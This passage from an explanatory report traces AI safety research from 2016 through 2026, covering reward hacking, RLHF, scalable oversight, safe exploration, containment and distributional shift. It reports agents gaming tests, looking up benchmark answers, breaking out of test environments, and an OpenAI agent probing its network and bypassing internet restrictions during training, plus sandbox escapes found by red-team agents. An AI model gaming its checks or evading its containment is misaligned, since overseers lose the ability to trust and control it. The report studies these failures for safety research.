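OpenAI also called the incident an "outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. It reported that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. This suggests that deployment safeguards matter a great deal, but OpenAI measured the effect itself, after the incident. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company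 had earlier failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

Wijk and colleagues' independent investigation confirmed only part of this account. They concentrated on the week of 7 to 13 July, and the earlier incidents in training were outside their scope. They spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools they called "often-unreliable" to analyse the records. They could assess what the agents did and wrote that week, but the claim that training explains this behaviour rests on OpenAI's own review.

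### Ordinary bugs or a general problem?

A sceptic could attribute all of this to badly designed tests. The boat's reward was easy to repair, METR's worst results came from tasks that exposed their scoring code, and OpenAI gave its agents impossible tasks. NIST, the US standards agency, lists other cases that look like simple leaks. Scale AI, a company that evaluates models, found some of them looking up benchmark answers online. Those models' performance dropped by about 15% when it blocked access to Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmarks. Agents on a software-repair test read about later changes to the code in the project's history. Engineers can fix such flaws one at a time, and OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the hacks it has observed.

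Amodei and colleagues anticipated this objection in 2016. They acknowledged that wrong objectives might look like unrelated failures of competence by individual designers. But they argued that these objectives have "general causes", such as goals that an agent can only partly observe, so research on those causes could help with many cases at once.

A mathematical argument supports their view. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* calls a proxy unhackable if a policy that does better on the proxy never does worse on the true reward. It shows that, across all policies that can choose their actions with some randomness, a pair of rewards can be unhackable only if the two always rank policies the same way or one of them is constant, and so useless as a guide. This means that a bad policy with a high proxy reward exists, but not that training will find it. Unhackable pairs outside these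 two exceptions do exist if the agent can choose only from a limited set of policies.

The experiments on over-optimisation show that training can find reward-hacking policies without a programming error. Gao and colleagues' scorer worked as intended, but the gold score still fell once optimisation went far enough.

Cases in which models tried to exploit flaws that didn't exist are harder for the sceptic to explain. On one of METR's programming tasks, models often wrongly assumed that the answers were available and wrote code to read them. METR wasn't sure that this counted as cheating, but a leak in the test can't explain it, because there were no answers to leak. The agents that tried to satisfy OpenAI's nonexistent check are similar. In both cases, the models seem to have brought a habit from training. A bug in an earlier environment may well have taught them that habit, but fixing the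 current test wouldn't remove it.

The problem of a score that diverges from the designer's intent did carry over from games to language models. The boat agent had learned one trick in one game, but language models can apply what they learn from cheating to unfamiliar tasks, and they can often explain why cheating is wrong. Repairing the tests, as the sceptic suggests, is therefore necessary but not enough. Developers also have to repair their training environments, and find the faults before models learn from them.

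Anthropic reached a similar view after its own models were involved in cybersecurity incidents. Its pre-release checks had not predicted misbehaviour that severe, and it expected reward hacking to become harder to reduce as models advance. It has since repaired or removed some faulty training environments and added a test in which a misconfigured task has no permitted solution, to see what a model does. The test resembles the trip wires listed in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and has the same weakness, because a model that recognises it may behave well only while being tested.

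## How did scalable oversight move from games to language models?

A developer who can't write a reward function that resists cheating could have people judge the agent's work instead. But careful judgement is slow, and an agent may need thousands of hours of practice. Amodei and colleagues called this problem "scalable supervision" in the abstract of the 2016 paper and nearly always "scalable oversight" in the body. Later researchers kept the second name but changed its meaning. In 2016 the difficulty was that careful judgements took too long to collect often. Researchers who work on language models now mostly use the term for tasks that people can't judge well even with plenty of time.

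### Rewards on a fraction of the runs

Amodei and colleagues described the problem as semi-supervised RL. The agent sees its reward on only some of its runs, but its final score counts all of them. Suppose a robot cleans an office 1,000 times and the owner inspects 100 of the results. The crudest method applies ordinary RL to only the 100 inspected runs, which makes learning very slow. A better method would learn from all 1,000, ideally almost as fast as if the owner had inspected every one.

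The 2016 paper suggested several ways to do this:

- Train a model to predict the reward, and use its predictions for the runs that nobody judged, with less weight on the uncertain ones.
- Let the agent ask for its reward when the answer would be most useful, such as after a striking event.
- Use the unjudged runs to learn how the environment behaves, since this requires no rewards.
- Give the agent rough hints about many decisions at once, which Amodei and colleagues called distant supervision.
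- Divide the work among a hierarchy of agents.

In hierarchical RL, the last of these, a manager agent might treat "clean the third floor" as one action that takes all morning. It gives smaller jobs, such as emptying the bins, to sub-agents and rewards them itself. The owner judges only the morning's result, while the sub-agents still receive frequent rewards. Amodei and colleagues thought this approach particularly promising, although they noted in a footnote that sub-agents might fail to serve the manager's real goals, just as the manager might fail to serve its owner's.

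An agent that receives few rewards has to find easily observed signs that predict them and learn when those signs are reliable. The robot could discover that the owner's answer to "is the room clean?" usually matches a detailed inspection, and later that visible dirt usually matches the owner's answer. Amodei and colleagues thought this might even encourage honesty. If the robot hides a mess under the rug, the owner looks pleased but the inspection goes badly, so the owner's reaction no longer predicts the inspection result. The argument works only if the inspection eventually finds the mess.

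### Learning from pairs of clips

A year later, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) put the learned reward and the agent's requests for feedback into practice. Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, worked on it with researchers at DeepMind. When Kaufman asked Amodei that July what research he wanted to see, Amodei gave this paper as an example of work that helps research on goals catch up with the rest of machine learning.

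The method has three parts, which run at the same time:

1. The agent acts in a simulated world, and an RL algorithm changes its policy to earn more predicted reward.
2. The system selects pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long. A person picks the better clip, calls them equal or declines to compare them.
3. A neural network, the reward model, learns to assign rewards that would explain the person's choices. Its output is the predicted reward in the first part.

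The reward model turns rewards into choices with a standard formula:

P(person prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards that the model assigns to the two clips. If they are 2 and 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that the person prefers the first clip. Only the difference matters, so totals of 12 and 11 also give 73%. Equal totals give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Chess ratings work similarly, using the gap between two players' ratings to predict who will win. If the person picks the second clip, training raises that clip's reward and lowers the other's.

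People sometimes click carelessly, even when one clip is plainly better. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed 10% of answers were random, which lowers the 73% to about 71%. They asked for comparisons rather than numerical scores because people gave comparisons more consistently.

In most of the tests the simulator had a true reward, which the researchers hid from the agent and used to measure its progress. They also hid the ends of runs, because a simulation that stops whenever a robot falls over gives away that falling is bad. For three other behaviours they had no reward function at all:

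| Task | Comparisons by people | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 each | Nearly as good as RL with the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Substantial learning on most games, with some failures |
| A one-legged robot doing backflips | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| A two-legged robot running on one leg | 800 | Success |
| Keeping level with other cars in the game *Enduro* | About 1,300 | Success for much of each run, but changes of background confused the agent |

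The failures were in the Atari games. With human feedback, the agent never got past the first level of *Q\*bert*, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. On *Space Invaders* and *Breakout*, it did worse than ordinary RL even when a program that knew the true reward made the comparisons. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had raised the hope in 2016 that an agent might learn *Space Invaders* from a few well-chosen questions about exploding ships. Choosing questions also helped less than expected. The system chose pairs of clips on which several copies of the reward model disagreed, and on some tasks this worked worse than choosing at random.

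Another failure appeared when the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start. In *Pong*, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so it repeated the same rally endlessly. The reward model had learned only part of the game from the early clips. People therefore had to keep comparing clips as the agent changed, which is a drawback for a method meant to save their time.

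Human feedback also worked better than the simulator's in some cases. *Enduro* gives points for overtaking, which an agent rarely manages by accident, but the human judges rewarded any progress towards it. The agent trained on their feedback did better than one trained by a comparable algorithm on the game's own score.

Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison on average. Five thousand comparisons took about five hours, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agent did. These are good results for the 2016 version of the problem, but each result with real human feedback in the robotics and Atari tests came from a single run, and the researchers themselves judged two of the robotics tasks and all three new behaviours.

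### From clips to text

In a language model, the policy is the model itself, and each action adds a word or part of a word. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of that year. Amodei and Christiano were again among the authors. The labellers saw four pieces of text and chose the best, and the reward model learned from their choices. Ziegler and colleagues then trained the language model on this reward:

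reward = score from the reward model − β × log(new probability / old probability)

The penalty compares the probabilities that the retrained model and the original model give to the same text. If retraining has made a summary eight times as likely, the natural logarithm of that ratio is about 2.1, and multiplying it by a β of 0.1 gives a penalty of 0.21. The penalty keeps the text coherent and close to the kind of text the reward model learned to judge.

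Changing the style of a story took little feedback. After 5,000 comparisons, labellers preferred the retrained model's continuations to the original's 88% of the time for cheerful text and 86% for vivid description. Summaries were harder, and with 60,000 comparisons the model became what Ziegler and colleagues called a "smart copier". It copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles.

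Copying kept the summaries accurate. Ziegler and colleagues found that 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained on human-written examples. But labellers preferred the copied Reddit summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time, and they liked the first three sentences of the post even better. The researchers suspected that some labellers were mainly checking for copying, because that is quick to check. The model had learned what the labellers rewarded, which differed from what the researchers wanted.

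One night, a programming error reversed the sign of both the reward and the penalty, so the model wrote fluent text that labellers would hate. Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the model soon produced nothing else, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. They suggested letting labellers halt training, much as Toyota's workers can pull a cord to stop the assembly line.

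Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, tried to improve the labelling. They collected comparisons in large batches, trained the labellers in detail and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Labellers then agreed with the researchers on 77% of pairs, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. The 2019 figure for Reddit summaries was 46%, but those labellers were picking one summary out of four, so guessing would give 25% agreement instead of 50%. The improvement was therefore smaller than the difference between the two figures.

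With feedback from almost 65,000 comparisons, a model with 1.3 billion parameters wrote summaries that labellers preferred to the Reddit posters' own 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times as large that was trained only to imitate the posters' summaries. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback reached about 65%, even after a correction for its longer summaries. It also summarised news articles well without any training on them.

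This work took far more labour and computing than the backflips had. Labellers worked for thousands of hours, and the RL for the larger model took the equivalent of 320 days on one graphics processor. Stiennon and colleagues also found that optimising too hard for the reward model eventually made the summaries worse, an effect Gao and colleagues later measured in detail. Stiennon's team lacked the money and time to test what the same effort would have achieved if spent on writing excellent example summaries. Their result therefore shows that training on feedback beats imitating ordinary Reddit users, which is a lower standard than imitating careful experts.

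In 2022 OpenAI's InstructGPT extended the approach from summaries to instructions of all kinds. People first wrote example answers for the model to imitate, then ranked the model's answers to supply the reward. That November OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained in a similar way.

### Did the authors scale up language models for this purpose?

Christiano later ran OpenAI's language-model alignment team, according to Filan (2021). Amodei led much of OpenAI's work on larger models before co-founding Anthropic. In a 2022 interview with the Future of Life Institute, he listed the 2016 paper and the human-preferences work among the projects Anthropic's founders had done together.

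The earliest evidence of the researchers' motives is in their papers. Ziegler and colleagues wrote in 2019 that people would need to talk with AI systems to supervise them on hard tasks, and that people use natural language to communicate complex ideas. They described their work as a step towards such supervision. In the same year Amodei told a journalist, "We want a language model that humans can give feedback on and interact with." He wanted one strong enough to hold a meaningful conversation about human values. According to the journalist's account, quoted in the critical essay *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists*, he thought GPT-2's predecessor was too limited for this.

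Amodei made a stronger claim in a later conversation among Anthropic's co-founders, which the company published. He said RLHF was "the whole reason for scaling these models up", because the existing models weren't smart enough for it. This is probably an overstatement. Olah immediately added that the safety team also wanted to forecast AI progress so that people would take the team and its concerns seriously. And Alec Radford, who built the first GPT models at OpenAI, had already shown enough promise for the company to give him more computing power. The papers and the 2019 interview do support the weaker claim that RLHF was one of the reasons, and they date from before Anthropic had a product to defend.

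In the same conversation, another founder recalled a hope that language models would have to pick up people's implicit knowledge and so would understand human values. Christiano had warned against relying on this hope when he advised researchers to work with RL. The two ideas proved compatible in practice, because predicting text gave the models much of the knowledge and feedback then trained them to use it in ways people approved of.

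### When people can't judge the answer

Semi-supervised RL assumes that a true reward exists and that someone can obtain it with enough effort. The office's owner can always spend another hour looking under the rugs. But someone who doesn't read Chinese can't judge a translation into Chinese by studying it longer or by comparing it with another translation. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues named such tasks as their main interest for future work and noted that it is particularly hard to tell whether a system performing them is doing what its designer intended.

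Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind proposed three related remedies in 2018, all of which use AI systems to help the person judge.

In amplification, which Christiano developed with Buck Shlegeris and Amodei, a person splits a hard question into easier ones and gives these to copies of the current model. The person combines the answers, the model learns to produce the combined answer directly, and the process repeats with harder questions. The method resembles hierarchical RL with a person as the manager. It works only if hard questions can be split into parts that are easy enough to answer reliably, and if small errors don't accumulate when the answers are combined.

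Debate, proposed by Geoffrey Irving with Christiano and Amodei, has two models argue against each other before a human judge, who rewards the winner. Suppose the question is whether a 300-page lease allows subletting. One model says yes and quotes clause 14, and the other quotes clause 90, which cancels it. The judge can decide correctly after reading only those two clauses. Debate is meant to work because a false claim should be harder to defend than to expose. A debater might still win with a false claim if the refutation is too long for the judge's patience or too hard for the judge to follow.

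*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* proposed recursive reward modelling, which keeps the 2017 method but gives the person judging trained AI assistants. A person comparing two long history books, for example, could use one assistant to check dates and another to summarise chapters. The comparisons then train the model that writes the books. People first train the assistants on tasks they can judge unaided, so any fault they miss there can affect later judgements.

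Tests came slowly because models had to be good enough to argue or to help. Ziegler and colleagues cited early evidence from 2019 that debate improved question answering when debaters quoted from a source text. Christiano later wrote, in the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, that he had expected debate and question splitting to start working with Curie, one of the smaller GPT-3 models, but he was wrong about the necessary size by a factor of about 100.

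Researchers also needed a way to tell whether a method had worked when nobody could judge the answers. In 2022, a group at Anthropic proposed using questions on which the model knows more than the participants but less than experts. Participants try to get correct answers with the model's help, and researchers use the experts' answers only to mark the results. Christiano and colleagues had done something similar in 2017, with the simulator's hidden rewards in place of the experts' answers. The 2022 method can't directly test supervision of a system that knows more than every expert, so researchers have to assume that what works below that level also works above it.

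Developers also replaced some human judges with models. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* reports that Constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against a written list of principles, reduced the company's dependence on human feedback. This eases the 2016 paper's problem of limited human time, but it doesn't show that the model's judgements are right where people can't check them.

The 2026 experiment by Overman and Bayati is closer to the newer problem, because some of the overseers that restrained their software agent were weaker models than the agent. But those overseers had to recognise risky actions, which may be much easier than recognising a false answer to a hard question.

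### Did RLHF make AI safer or only easier to sell?

Critics of RLHF object that it solved a commercial problem. In the discussion with Christiano soon after ChatGPT's release, one critic argued that RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and was responsible for most of the product's success. He estimated that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and worried that it had set off a race between Google and Microsoft.

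Christiano replied that the underlying model had improved a lot since GPT-3 and that training on good example dialogues would have had a very similar effect. He had seen only modest differences between OpenAI models trained with and without RLHF. The critic pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had insulted and threatened users. He believed it had been built without RLHF, but this was an outsider's guess. Stiennon and colleagues had not compared human feedback with equally expensive examples, the comparison that would have helped most here.

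The two also disagreed about whether someone else would have done the same work. Christiano thought that Schulman, whose team he credited with ChatGPT, would have built it or something equally good anyway. The critic answered that Schulman was partly motivated by safety, and might have stopped if someone had persuaded him that RLHF was removing a commercial obstacle. Their estimates of ChatGPT's effect eventually moved closer together. Christiano accepted that it might have raised that year's investment by 2–5%, and guessed that its release had brought AGI forward by one to four weeks. The critic guessed 8 to 16 weeks.

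Amodei had faced a milder version of this objection in 2017. Kaufman asked him why anyone should work on making systems do as they are told for altruistic reasons, when industry already wanted such systems. Amodei replied that the benefits of safety research come more in the long run than in the short run, so companies will do too little of it. He told Wiblin, years before ChatGPT, that his work might speed up AI progress a little, "although that's probably a minor effect".

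RLHF also trains a model to produce output that people approve of, which may not be correct. The copied summaries of 2019 are a clear example. Ziegler and colleagues warned that their models had an incentive to exploit quirks of the labelling process. Even the better reward models of 2020 favoured longer summaries more than people did.

Defenders of the method can point to the same two studies. OpenAI found the fault in 2019, changed how it worked with labellers and had much better summaries a year later. Researchers can improve a method that already works on real models, and before 2017 nobody had shown that people could train a modern RL system this way with a practical amount of human feedback. But the researchers could fix the summaries because they could read the originals and see what was wrong. They couldn't fix an answer in the same way if nobody could see its faults.

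Christiano doesn't count every advance in RLHF as an advance in safety. He expects simple versions to run into trouble, partly because the consequences of an action are hard to evaluate, and partly because a system might behave well until it could do harm too quickly for anyone to correct it. The objection he found most convincing was that most of the research that built on RLHF didn't work well on models of GPT-3's size, so safety researchers could have left RLHF to others and spent those years on methods they could already test on small models.

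## What became of safe exploration and distributional shift?

Safe exploration and distributional shift remain problems even when feedback is perfect. Exploration can be unsafe because feedback comes after the act, so a judge can mark a robot down for putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet only once the damage is done. Distributional shift means that a robot that has earned good marks in one building may still behave badly in the next. Only safe exploration requires a learner that acts, so comparing the two problems is a useful test of the RL framing. If Amodei and colleagues were right to state safety problems in terms of RL, the research on exploration should have proved useful once powerful systems began to learn by acting.

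### Ways to explore without a disaster

Agents commonly explore by acting at random now and then, a rule that takes no account of danger. R-max doesn't either, because it treats every untried action as promising, even when the action is a cleaning robot putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Amodei and colleagues thought more sophisticated rules could be worse, because an agent that sticks to one bad plan for a long time may do more harm than one that occasionally acts at random.

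Engineers usually dealt with the problem by hand. They could program a robot helicopter to override its learned policy and climb whenever it came too close to the ground. This works if only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all in advance, but a program running a power grid can fail in far too many ways to list. The 2016 paper described six more general routes:

- Change the objective so that rare disasters count for more. Suppose one way of mopping earns 10 points but loses 1,000 in one run out of a thousand, and a slower way always earns 8. The first has the higher average, about 9, but an agent that maximises its worst result picks the second.
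- Start from an expert's demonstrations, so that the agent has less to discover and can stay close to what the expert did.
- Let the agent make its mistakes in a simulator, then have it act more cautiously in the real world.
- Keep the agent in a region where it can recover from even the worst action. A quadcopter high above the ground can try almost anything, because a person or another program has time to rescue it.
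- Check each move against a trusted policy. The agent may dive towards the ground as long as the trusted policy could still pull out.
- Ask a person before any risky action.

All of these methods require prior knowledge, such as how harmful a disaster would be, what the simulator leaves out, or where the safe region ends. Asking a person also brings back the oversight problem, because an agent may explore too often or too fast for anyone to keep up. The agent therefore has to judge for itself which actions are risky, and it needs something safe to do while it waits for an answer.

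### Four hours of human supervision

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested human oversight of RL agents playing Atari games. The agents were model-free, meaning they learned from experience without building a model to predict the results of their actions. The paper argued that, for such agents, having a person ready to intervene was the only existing way to prevent every catastrophe. A person watched the agent for four hours and blocked dangerous actions. The researchers then used supervised learning to train a network to imitate the person's decisions and take over the blocking.

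When the catastrophes were simple, this prevented all of them and didn't affect the agent's learning. An ordinary RL agent failed at the same task because of catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses earlier lessons as it learns later ones. Agents trained with penalties are prone to this because once they learn to avoid a disaster, they stop seeing examples of it.

Saunders and colleagues then extrapolated to harder environments and concluded that their system would need an infeasible amount of human labour. A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how the labour can grow. If the blocking network needs 1,000 examples of dangerous actions and one action in 100 is dangerous, the person has to watch 100,000 actions, which takes about 28 hours at one a second. If only one in 100,000 is dangerous, the person has to watch 100 million, which takes more than three years without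 a break. This kind of supervision therefore takes more labour the rarer the accident is, and rare accidents are often the ones that matter most.

Robotics researchers still work on safe exploration. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes several systems in which a person takes over from a robot that is exploring unsafely or getting nowhere. One of them treats the takeover as a negative reward, so the person's correction needn't be near-optimal. These systems generally rely on an operator to watch, decide when to step in and supply the correction. In *UniIntervene++*, a second agent that learns alongside the robot's policy decides when to step in and supplies the correction, with the person as a backstop. This saves labour much as the blocking network did, but the robot then depends on two learners instead of one.

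### Safety Gym and constrained RL

In 2019 Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, predicted that the problem would become more urgent. Developers trained most RL agents in simulators, where accidents are harmless. But people are hard to simulate, so the three researchers expected developers to start training agents directly in the real world. They proposed constrained RL as the standard way to state the problem. The agent receives a cost for unsafe events, separate from its reward, and the designer sets a limit d:

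maximise the average total reward, subject to average total cost ≤ d

Constraining an agent's average cost differs from subtracting a penalty from its reward. With a constraint, in OpenAI's words, quoted by Packt Hub, "we pick outcomes, and let algorithms figure out the trade-offs". Suppose a robot can take a short route, which earns 10 and has an average cost of 4, or a detour, which earns 6 and has a cost of 0. With a penalty of weight β, the short route is worth 10 − 4β, so the robot always takes it if β is below 1 and never if β is above 1. A designer who would accept an average cost of 1 can't reliably get that result from any fixed weight. A constrained agent can take the short route on a quarter of its runs, for an average reward of 7 and an average cost of exactly 1.

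The Lagrangian method is one way to train such an agent. It still uses a penalty weight, but raises it while the agent's cost is over the limit and lowers it otherwise. Overman and Bayati later took a similar approach with software agents.

OpenAI released *Safety Gym* (2019), the set of environments that went with the proposal. Its 18 environments combine three simulated robots, three tasks (reaching a place, pressing a button and pushing a box) and two levels of difficulty. The robot incurs a cost when it runs into the hazards and obstacles around it, which include the vases from the 2016 paper.

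Ray and colleagues compared two ordinary RL algorithms, PPO and TRPO, with Lagrangian versions of both and with constrained policy optimisation (CPO). The ordinary algorithms did not account for the safety limit, so they earned high rewards but had many accidents. The Lagrangian versions mostly stayed close to the limit but earned less reward as a result. CPO usually exceeded the limit, even though it was designed for problems with limits. According to Neurohive's *OpenAI Releases Safety Gym for Reinforcement Learning*, the existing methods solved the simplest environments easily, but the hardest were too difficult for them.

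The formula only loosely fits the stated aim. Ray and colleagues wrote that some errors are unacceptable and that a robot should never injure anyone while exploring, but a limit on average cost permits some injuries unless d is zero. The agents also learned which actions were costly mainly by taking them, whereas OpenAI hoped for something like a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having any. The 2016 paper had asked for a suite with both physical and abstract catastrophes, but Safety Gym has only physical ones. *GUARD* (2023) introduced a larger benchmark, built partly on Safety Gym, and still described safe RL as having open problems.

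### Language models that learn with tools

Ray and colleagues expected training to shift to the real world, but for several years that shift mattered little to the most capable AI systems. A language model that learns to predict a fixed collection of text doesn't explore. RLHF does let it try different answers, but during training those answers go to a reward model and don't affect anyone. The problem of safe exploration came back when developers began using RL on tasks in which a model runs code and searches the web, because a command can do damage before any reward arrives.

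In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic interrupted such training. Anthropic's first interruption came before any public incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a freeze of about a month, starting in April, on all changes to the environments in which the company trains its production models. Staff had been creating environments faster than they could check them. During the freeze they flagged more than 10% of those in use for faults such as broken tasks and opportunities for reward hacking, and returned them to use only after fixing them.

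The summer's pauses followed security incidents during testing, including the one at Hugging Face. In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. Anthropic paused its riskier RL environments for several weeks. By the end of August it had resumed most of this training, but some environments were still paused until they had a manual review or a better monitor.

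Then, on 20 September, an OpenAI agent broke its restrictions during training. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes the company's report. The agent's task was to identify a person from a set of clues, using a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it began testing its network access, found a gap in the restrictions and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. An automatic shutdown didn't work as expected, and staff stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It also stopped training that model for good, "even though the existing reward signal already correctly penalised this behaviour".

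If OpenAI is right about the reward signal, this is a clear case of the safe exploration problem, in which the objective is right and the harm comes during learning. A correct penalty makes an agent less likely to repeat an action, but it can't undo the first attempt, and it teaches little if the agent rarely triggers it. The episode also resembles the consistent, planned exploration that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes as potentially more harmful than random moves. OpenAI called the behaviour misalignment because the agent had got around a restriction. It can be both misalignment and a safe exploration problem, since the first term describes what the agent had learned to do and the second explains why the penalty hadn't prevented it.

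### Containment instead of cautious learning

Neither company's August post mentions constrained RL or any other method from the safe-exploration literature. OpenAI based its response on monitoring, alignment and security. Anthropic similarly said in Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) that the pauses gave it time to deploy real-time monitoring and harden its sandboxes.

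OpenAI went further in the autumn. On 23 October, Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that the company would no longer allow its frontier models onto the internet during training. According to the announcement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI had built an "offline world", a cached version of the web in which agents can still learn to browse, search and use applications. RL training of the frontier models had resumed on 1 October.

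Several of these measures closely match approaches in the 2016 paper. The offline web is a simulator, and a sandbox is a bounded region. Anthropic built a classifier for its test environments that blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It then adapted the classifier for RL training, taking care not to give the model an incentive to evade it. The classifier resembles the blocking network that Saunders and colleagues used. But isolation and monitoring are also routine in computer security, and neither company credits the exploration research, so these similarities are weak evidence that the research influenced them.

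Constrained RL would have been hard to use here in any case. Safety Gym's simulator registers every collision, but a company training a language model has to recognise unauthorised actions among an enormous variety of commands. If it has a classifier that can do this in time, it can block the action instead of penalising the agent for it. A limit on the average number of break-ins can also still allow some, and each one harms someone.

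Containment is weak when the agent may be able to change the boundary. A quadcopter can't move the ground closer, but an agent skilled at finding software flaws may find one in its sandbox. After the September incident, OpenAI had teams of its own agents look for such flaws. The agents found ways to escape sandboxes and reach the live internet, according to the company, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI says the agents found no easy way to do this while hiding their activity from its monitors, and that it fixed the weaknesses. METR and Redwood Research, which had found other flaws in an earlier review, said they hadn't verified OpenAI's fixes for those flaws, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

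OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the activity being monitored. The company aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying and gave staff another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. An agent can do a great deal in that hour, and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" raised the same difficulty about asking people to check exploratory actions.

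The pauses were also limited. In late November, Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), citing Axios, reported that both companies had confirmed specific delays for safety reasons but no general halt. Anthropic, for instance, had postponed a stage of pre-training, in which a model first learns from large amounts of data.

OpenAI says training doesn't require the live internet. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" predicted that some real-world exploration would probably always be necessary, because no simulator captures everything. If an agent trains on a stored copy of the web and then works on the live web, the difference between the two is a distributional shift.

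### Correcting for a known shift

The simplest remedy for distributional shift applies when developers know how conditions will change. Suppose a speech recogniser has been trained mostly on clean recordings, but its users will be in noisy places half the time:

| Recording | Share in training | Share in use | Error rate | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90% | 50% | 5% | 0.56 |
| Noisy | 10% | 50% | 40% | 5 |

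The training mixture suggests an error rate of 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 40%, or 8.5%. In use the rate will be 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 40%, or 22.5%. A developer can predict this without collecting new recordings by giving each old one a weight:

weight = p*(x) / p₀(x)

Here p₀(x) is how common a recording x is in training and p*(x) is how common it is in use. A clean recording gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and a noisy one gets a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. Among 1,000 recordings, the recogniser makes 45 errors on the 900 clean ones and 40 on the 100 noisy ones. After weighting, these count as 25 and 200 errors, or 225 in 1,000, which gives the correct error rate of 22.5%. Training on the weighted recordings can also improve the recogniser, because errors on noisy speech then count more.

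Amodei and colleagues pointed out that the estimate becomes very unreliable when the two distributions are far apart. If only one of the 1,000 recordings is noisy, its weight is 500. The predicted error rate is then about 2.5% if the recogniser gets that recording right and about 52.5% if it gets it wrong. If no recording is noisy, the method fails completely, because the weight would be 0.5 divided by zero and there would be no noisy recording to apply it to.

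The method also assumes that the right answer for a given input stays the same, an assumption researchers call covariate shift. A recording that sounds like "pin" usually means "pin", but many speakers in the American South pronounce "pen" the same way. If developers deploy the recogniser there and the recording doesn't reveal where the speaker is from, the same sound may need a different transcript. Developers can't check the assumption without transcripts from the new place, so the recogniser may fail without anyone noticing.

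### Recognising unfamiliar conditions

A less ambitious aim is to detect when a model is doing badly, even if no one can yet improve it. The 2016 paper described ways to estimate a model's error rate from unlabelled data. Suppose two speech recognisers answer the same yes-or-no question and make independent mistakes. If each is wrong 10% of the time, they agree on 82% of cases, because both are right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. If each is wrong 40% of the time, they agree on only 52%. So a fall in agreement suggests that errors have risen, even when nobody knows the right answers. This method fails if the recognisers make the same mistakes, which is quite likely if they learned from the same recordings.

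Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) tested a simpler method a few months later in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. A classifier usually assigns a probability to every possible label and picks the most probable one. They used the probability of the chosen label as a warning signal. It tended to be lower for wrong answers and for inputs unlike the training data than for correct answers. This held in image, text and speech tasks. A system could therefore pass its least confident cases to a person.

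The probabilities themselves were misleading, though. When Hendrycks and Gimpel gave random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, it assigned a probability of about 91% to its answer. Such probabilities can help rank inputs by how suspicious they are, but a classifier that assigns 91% to its answers isn't necessarily right 91% of the time. The speech experiment proposed in the 2016 paper was meant to produce confidence levels that match how often the system is right.

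After a warning, the system still has to act. Amodei and colleagues suggested asking a person or falling back on a cautious policy, but sometimes there is no time to ask, or it is unclear what to ask. An agent can also experiment where little is at stake, for example by trying a potentially dangerous chemical reaction in a controlled setting. Responding well to distributional shift may therefore depend on safe exploration.

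### When skills carry over and goals don't

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues studied agents that remain capable in new conditions but use their abilities to pursue the wrong goal. This failure differs from that of a speech recogniser that loses its skill when the speech is noisy.

The best-known example from Langosco and colleagues is *CoinRun*, a game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. In another game, agents earned reward for opening chests, which required keys. Agents trained where keys were scarce kept collecting more than they could use where keys were plentiful.

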